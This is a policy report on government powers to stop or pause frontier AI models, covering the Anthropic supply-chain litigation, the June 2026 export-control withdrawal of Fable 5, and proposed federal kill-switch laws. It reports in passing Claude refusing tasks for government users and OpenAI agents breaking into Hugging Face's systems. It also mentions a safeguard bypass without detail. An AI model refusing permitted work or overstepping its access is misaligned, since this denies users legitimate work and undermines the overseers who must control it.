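| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refusal to suspend it, 8 April; 2–1 ruling for the Pentagon, 25 September | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

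Lin's August judgment also covered Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded its powers under § 3252. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions had been taken. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying the company as a potential saboteur. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could impose much wider penalties on a company for criticising the government.

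The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its use. Two of the three judges held that the definition requires no hostile motive, so a supplier that restricts what its product will do can qualify. They also rejected the retaliation claim. The extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed.

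Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at people who subvert systems by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading treats ordinary licence terms as security risks. Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, defends it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

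The courts also gave different accounts of the facts. The appeals judges stressed that Claude had more than once refused tasks for government users. Lin found that the refusals the government repeatedly cited occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin also found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its two prohibitions on the military version or see what the Pentagon was doing with it. If that is right, the Pentagon risked a contract dispute rather than a model that stopped working during an operation.

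Neither result is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's August judgment. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

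Even so, the dispute shows how quickly the executive can exclude a company. The formal designations came a week after Hegseth met Amodei. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion. Lin blocked the wider measures 23 days after the designations, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force for more than six months while the appeals court considered it.

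The court had refused to suspend that designation in April, even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing military supplies during a war. Interim rulings like these could decide whether a pause works, because an order that lasted six months before a court struck it down would still have delayed a model by longer than the gap between many frontier releases.

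The case also shows the limits of these powers. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. MeriTalk reported that after the April ruling the company was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. The designation did not affect its training runs or keep it from retaking the technical lead in November. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, a serious loss but small compared with the compute agreements it was signing in the same months. Because the Pentagon was trying to remove safety restrictions, its victory in September is only indirect evidence that courts would support officials who wanted to impose them.

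### Objections to using these powers for a pause

The most general objection is the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political significance. A halt to frontier training would almost certainly qualify. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, who want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, conclude that the doctrine and other rules of administrative law will require Congress to pass new legislation. (Scher works at the same institute as Barnett.)

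The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs illustrates the risk. The government argued that the emergency economic powers law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, also let him tax them. The Court rejected this argument six to three. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A president could therefore still lose even after persuading judges to set the doctrine aside.

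A president needs legal authority to seize private companies even during a war. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them producing during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Defenders of executive action have some good replies. Rozenshtein acknowledges that the Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government direct the economy, so orders close to its normal use have the clear authorisation the doctrine requires. The tariff ruling concerned a power to tax, which the emergency law never mentions, but that law does include the power to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did twice in 2026. These arguments are strongest for a narrow order against one company over a specific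 threat. They are much weaker for a general pause on training above a threshold, which would look like a new system of regulation.

Freedom of speech raises separate difficulties for both Congress and the president. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged the rules that required a licence to export it. Courts sided with him, treating readable source code as expression, though the litigation never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read, discuss and teach them, but probably not model weights, which instruct a machine and communicate nothing to a human reader.

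If they are right, the government has more freedom to control finished models than to control research. Classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment someone produces it. The government dropped that case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

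Approval before release is easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to judge it as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful if the procedure is fair. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court accepted that a state could license films before their release if the censors decided quickly and a court promptly reviewed any refusal. Mark and Scher think the larger obstacle is that agencies make rules slowly and may not keep up with AI.

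A limit on training compute is easier still to reconcile with free speech, because it restricts what people do with chips and leaves them free to publish. But Barnett's version of a pause also restricts research, because more efficient algorithms would undermine the limit. The research restrictions, which would keep the limit effective over several years, are therefore the part of the pause most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

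Courts sometimes uphold severe restrictions on technology companies when Congress has clearly authorised them. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's national security reasons. Trump then put off enforcing the law for about a year.

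## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Anthropic lost military business because of the Pentagon's measures against it, but the public could still use its models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from every customer, three days after their release. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

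### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which it considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), automated filters on Fable 5 passed requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

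On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Digital Today, citing Politico, describes an emergency meeting of senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The officials then tried to reach Amodei, who took the call about 75 minutes later.

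The two sides give different accounts of Friday's events. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. According to the same article, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running after officials had asked it to stop.

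At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

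The company had turned down a request that afternoon, but it obeyed the order in under five hours. It had most recently been valued at more than $900 billion and had confidentially filed to go public only weeks before. That same night, it publicly disagreed with the order.

### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer's billing address does not reveal their citizenship. Many people also use a model through other companies' products, without an account with its developer. One American business might pass on requests from staff and contractors in a dozen countries.

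Lutnick seems to have understood this. When Amodei told him on Friday evening that the company could not keep the model available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point." *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the exchange, which came from people familiar with the call. If their account is right, the government wanted a full withdrawal and chose export controls as the means. The controls gave it legal power over foreign users' access, and it relied on the practical difficulty of separating those users from everyone else.

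### Export-control law and how it applied

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Its rules also cover some transfers inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under this rule, an export order could apply to people living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

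The department normally adds a new control by publishing a rule. It can act much faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that certain exports now need a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular customers. The June letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

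Sources conflict on how much is known about the order's legal basis. The government never published the letter, and in October Perez still described the directive as unpublished and its basis as unstated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. Lawyers have therefore been able to study the leaked text.

That text cites two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, § 744.22, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick did not explain why Fable or Mythos posed that risk.

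Before the text leaked, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. How plausible that framework is depends on exactly what the government was controlling.

| What the government might control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
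| The weights | People abroad who would receive a copy, and foreign employees who handle the weights directly | Few, but ordinary users never receive the weights, so they could carry on |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter did not identify any such answers, or any controlled item they would help someone to build or use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department had long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export |

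The government could remove the models only under the broadest of these readings, which also has the weakest legal basis. The Commerce Department's export bureau told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

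The government could reply that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because someone can ask the model a vast number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities through this technique, called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that an engineer can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The order's geographical reach is even harder to defend, since a rule about the intelligence services of a few named countries does not obviously justify cutting off Canadians.

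On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised some of the same doubts in a letter to Lutnick, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies, and who in the administration would decide when access could return.

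Anthropic did not sue. Thezvi guessed that the company would probably win if a judge considered the substance of the case, but that a lawsuit would mostly end any chance of a settlement with the White House. Getting a judge to consider the substance would also have been difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts the department's export decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the claim that an official acted wholly outside the law.

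### The dispute over the danger

The government never published its evidence. The public heard its case from officials, mostly anonymous, and from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a bypass that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also said Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on AI security that Trump had signed that month. The order's testing arrangements were voluntary.

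Another explanation was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this claim relied on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

Anthropic agreed that a bypass existed but denied that it mattered much. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases by frontier developers, because no company can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. Anthropic later tested other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws.

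Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of computer systems ask. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, even before the company improved them.

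Anthropic has the stronger argument about how serious this bypass was, although nearly all the public evidence comes from the company or from an expert it chose. The government might still answer that it was worried about what else the same method could unlock. Hoefer describes two tests that officials could use. They can ask whether a model adds materially to what an attacker could already do, or they can act whenever a dangerous ability is present, even if other models share it. The first test avoids restricting harmless products but requires detailed knowledge of every rival model. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before irreversible harm occurs, but almost any frontier model might fail it.

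The Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw the models without having to prove anything to a court, to Congress or to the company. The same lack of procedure would let a government stop a harmless model or punish a company it disliked. On the night of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

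### The staged return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Other governments had little influence. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but the administration refused, according to reports that thezvi collected. The refusal also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable before its release.

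Lutnick first eased the order after two weeks. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again too. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", but gives no further detail.

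Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for official testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

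The government got a repair to one filter and promises from Anthropic about future releases. But the promises were voluntary and did not bind Anthropic's competitors.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming launch of its new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". By 9 July the model was generally available.

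No legal order backed the request. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. He​ also notes that Trump's June executive order expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

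Anthropic turned down an informal request on 12 June. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI accepted one, having seen what happened to its rival. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk crossing the White House. OpenAI's behaviour fits that prediction but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had better relations with the administration, and it said it agreed because a limited launch offered the strongest path to a wider one within weeks.

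If the threat did matter, its effect went well beyond the order's legal force. Such pressure works best for short delays, because a company facing a year without new products would have much more reason to go to court.

### The limits of the order

The Commerce Department could remove Fable quickly because Anthropic had not published the weights. Customers used the model on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, and those companies could cut off access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the department could not have recalled the copies by sending the company a letter. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that, by its own reasoning, the administration could not permit anyone to publish a model as capable as Mythos. It would therefore have to act before publication.

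The order also did not restrict training. Anthropic's American employees could keep using both models and start building the next one. Their foreign colleagues regained access to Mythos on 26 June, five days before the public regained access to Fable. This would do little to reassure anyone whose main fear is that a company will use a powerful model to develop a more powerful one.

Export law gives the government some indirect leverage over development because frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting ban on these researchers' access would make it very hard to recruit the people American AI depends on, and might exclude some of those needed to fix the safeguards. Such a ban would slow a laboratory down haphazardly, but a company with enough American engineers could continue.

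The order did not apply to developers outside the United States. McGuire observed that such a regime works only if every company with comparable models is under American jurisdiction, and Chinese companies are not. Anthropic found in its tests that one Chinese model could already do what had alarmed officials about Fable, and that model remained available throughout.

The nineteen days also did not test how long the government could have kept the order in place. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale, so most customers had an alternative. Rozenshtein thought that both sides wanted a quick settlement, and that the government wanted one because a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

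The only known lawsuit ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once access returned. No court has decided whether letting a foreigner use an American model counts as an export, so the next company to receive such a letter can still contest it on that ground.

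## Safety laws for frontier AI and which of them allow a stop

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick made Anthropic withdraw Fable in June 2026, he used an export law because Congress had not passed a law on dangerous AI models. Three American states and the European Union have safety laws for frontier AI, but none of the state laws lets an official stop a model. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but it cannot halt training. Several proposals in Congress would go further, and some would let officials restrict work inside AI laboratories.

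### The laws already passed

A guardrail law can give an authority up to five powers. The mildest is to make companies disclose information. Stronger powers are to require outside audits, order corrections, and block or withdraw a release. The strongest would be to halt training.

| Law | Models or developers covered | Strongest power | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Require disclosure | January 2026 |
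| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Require disclosure | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Require annual outside audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

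California's law mostly holds companies to rules they write themselves. A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. But if the framework permits releasing a risky model, the company can do so without breaking that rule.

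New York's law is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. An auditor can report that a company ignored its framework but cannot keep the model off the market.

Audits may arrive sooner through a voluntary agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including the three leaders, promised them in September's White House commitment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December. That is at least a year before Illinois requires any audits, but no official can fine a company that misses the date or picks a lenient auditor.

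The legislatures of California and New York first passed stronger bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, as Perez notes. New York's bill, passed in June 2025, forbade developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The stronger versions failed because the governors were unwilling to sign them, and no court had ruled that either state lacked the power to impose them.

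### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm large enough to affect the whole European market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

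The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation gives it serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled any model.

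The Act lets developers release models without prior approval. If the Commission has a model withdrawn, the developer can still train the next one, because the Commission's power covers only what developers supply in Europe. The Act's better-known requirement for a "stop" button applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the button is for the person supervising the system, not a regulator.

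The British government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Lord Holmes reintroduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords that proposed a central AI authority and a responsible AI officer in each business using AI, but it contained no power to halt training.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

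Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, searched much more widely for legal powers to stop AI, surveying forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to negotiate that last point in June, after the models were already offline.

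Perez is concerned with systems already in operation, not with training. In Perez's account, a working stop requires a technical means of interruption, someone with the authority to use it, an agreed standard of evidence, and a decision about whose knowledge counts. An accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026 illustrates why a button alone is not enough. A man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee arrived. He later died. Anyone there had the right to press the button, and the danger was much easier to recognise than a flaw in an AI model.

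Perez also examined about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each incident, following a protocol fixed in advance. Perez retained 1,213 incidents, and in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been feasible, the models also coded what was missing, which was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system.

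The 80% figure is a poor estimate of how often stopping fails. If someone stops a system before it does damage, there may be no incident to record, so a collection of harms will tend to leave out the stops that worked best. Two language models can also agree because they make the same mistake. The incidents also range well beyond frontier models and include harms that no regulator could have prevented by switching a model off, such as a fake image already circulating.

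The result about agents matters more for frontier AI because it suggests that giving an official the authority to stop agents may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, a minister with the legal power to shut down a model would not have known which company to give the order to. Perez therefore proposes a duty to keep agents stoppable at every point where someone could halt them, along with emergency authority over the infrastructure they run on.

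### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would let the government block releases. Amodei explained the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company had previously favoured disclosure laws because the dangers were too uncertain to write good rules against them. By June, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether a new aircraft may carry passengers.

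Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. The government could block or deter a model's release, but only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their weights and report incidents promptly.

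Blocking a model's release would not address all four risks. As under the June order, the model would still be running inside the laboratory, where it could escape its developer's control or help to build a more powerful successor. Amodei acknowledged that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. By the autumn he wanted the government to be able to block training too.

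Critics object that rules written by the leading companies will protect those companies. Sacks pointed to the fixed costs. A leading company that helps design the tests can also choose ones its own models already pass, and a delay hurts a challenger more if customers already use the leader's products. A private tester that depends on a few large developers for income also has a reason not to fail their models.

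A compute threshold answers part of this objection by exempting small companies, although it doesn't help a new company that is large enough to compete at the frontier. A power to block models can also hurt the leading companies, since the first American company to lose a model to a government order was Anthropic. Mandatory testing also has support well beyond the industry. In September, consumer groups, safety organisations and others sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They called for mandatory, independent audits, but they also wanted the law to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set the standards. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to keep companies from writing the tests and choosing the testers than it is to have no tests.

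### Federal proposals

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later proposals were generally stronger.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would let the government do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Set federal rules for frontier developers | Draft from June, never introduced |
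| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan; Trahan alone on the revision | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency | In committee since July; revised in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Lieu (D) | Order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies | Proposed in July |
| Senate draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Block the release of unsafe models | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
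| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Draft text published on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Refuse approval for a release | Introduced on 3 December |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a detailed procedure for stopping a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Act would cover any developer that had trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A covered developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements and undergo an annual audit. If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and that spending reached $10 billion, it would also have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed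 by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Each violation of these rules could cost up to $1 million per day.

If the verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The company would have protections that Anthropic lacked in June. It would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and it could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court.

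Defying an order would cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million over 90 days for a single violation. A company with compute contracts worth hundreds of billions might pay that to stay ahead, so the criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably deter it more.

The power covers development, but it would be a poor basis for a general pause. The Secretary must find that a particular model presents a present or impending danger, and early in a training run there is little to test. Halting the whole industry would require a separate finding for each model, and new findings every 90 days. The department could raise the Act's compute threshold, but the summary includes no power to lower it. The emergency power would not cover an equally dangerous model built with less computing than the threshold.

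The July version would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies a predictable process. Officials might avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as concern about foreign military intelligence services, which Lutnick's letter cited.

The November revision keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act stronger. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government standards before release, and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit "the rate of growth in capabilities"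 and the inputs used to develop frontier models. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would provide legal authority for pacing, and a strict enough limit on growth might amount to a pause. Because Congress would have granted this power explicitly, the major questions doctrine would be less of an obstacle. The drawback is that, although the Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the Act became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, those measures would not start until July 2028.

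Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing, a company has to wait until the regulator decides, whereas under an emergency power it can carry on until the regulator steps in. Licensing is therefore safer if officials are likely to notice a danger late, but it would also delay harmless models.

The Senate draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency,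 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. To enforce the ban before anyone built such a system, regulators would need to recognise which training runs were likely to produce one. Experts have not agreed on a test, so the ban might still need a proxy such as a compute limit.

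### Preemption and the new Congress

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption, and the White House wants it to do so for AI. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a milder case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They called many of the state efforts serious but wrote that AI's risks cross state lines.

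Congressional support for preemption has weakened. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the bill itself addressed, a change that won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In September the Senate draft still would have overridden stronger state laws, but in December Hashim and colleagues found that neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two new rivals would do so.

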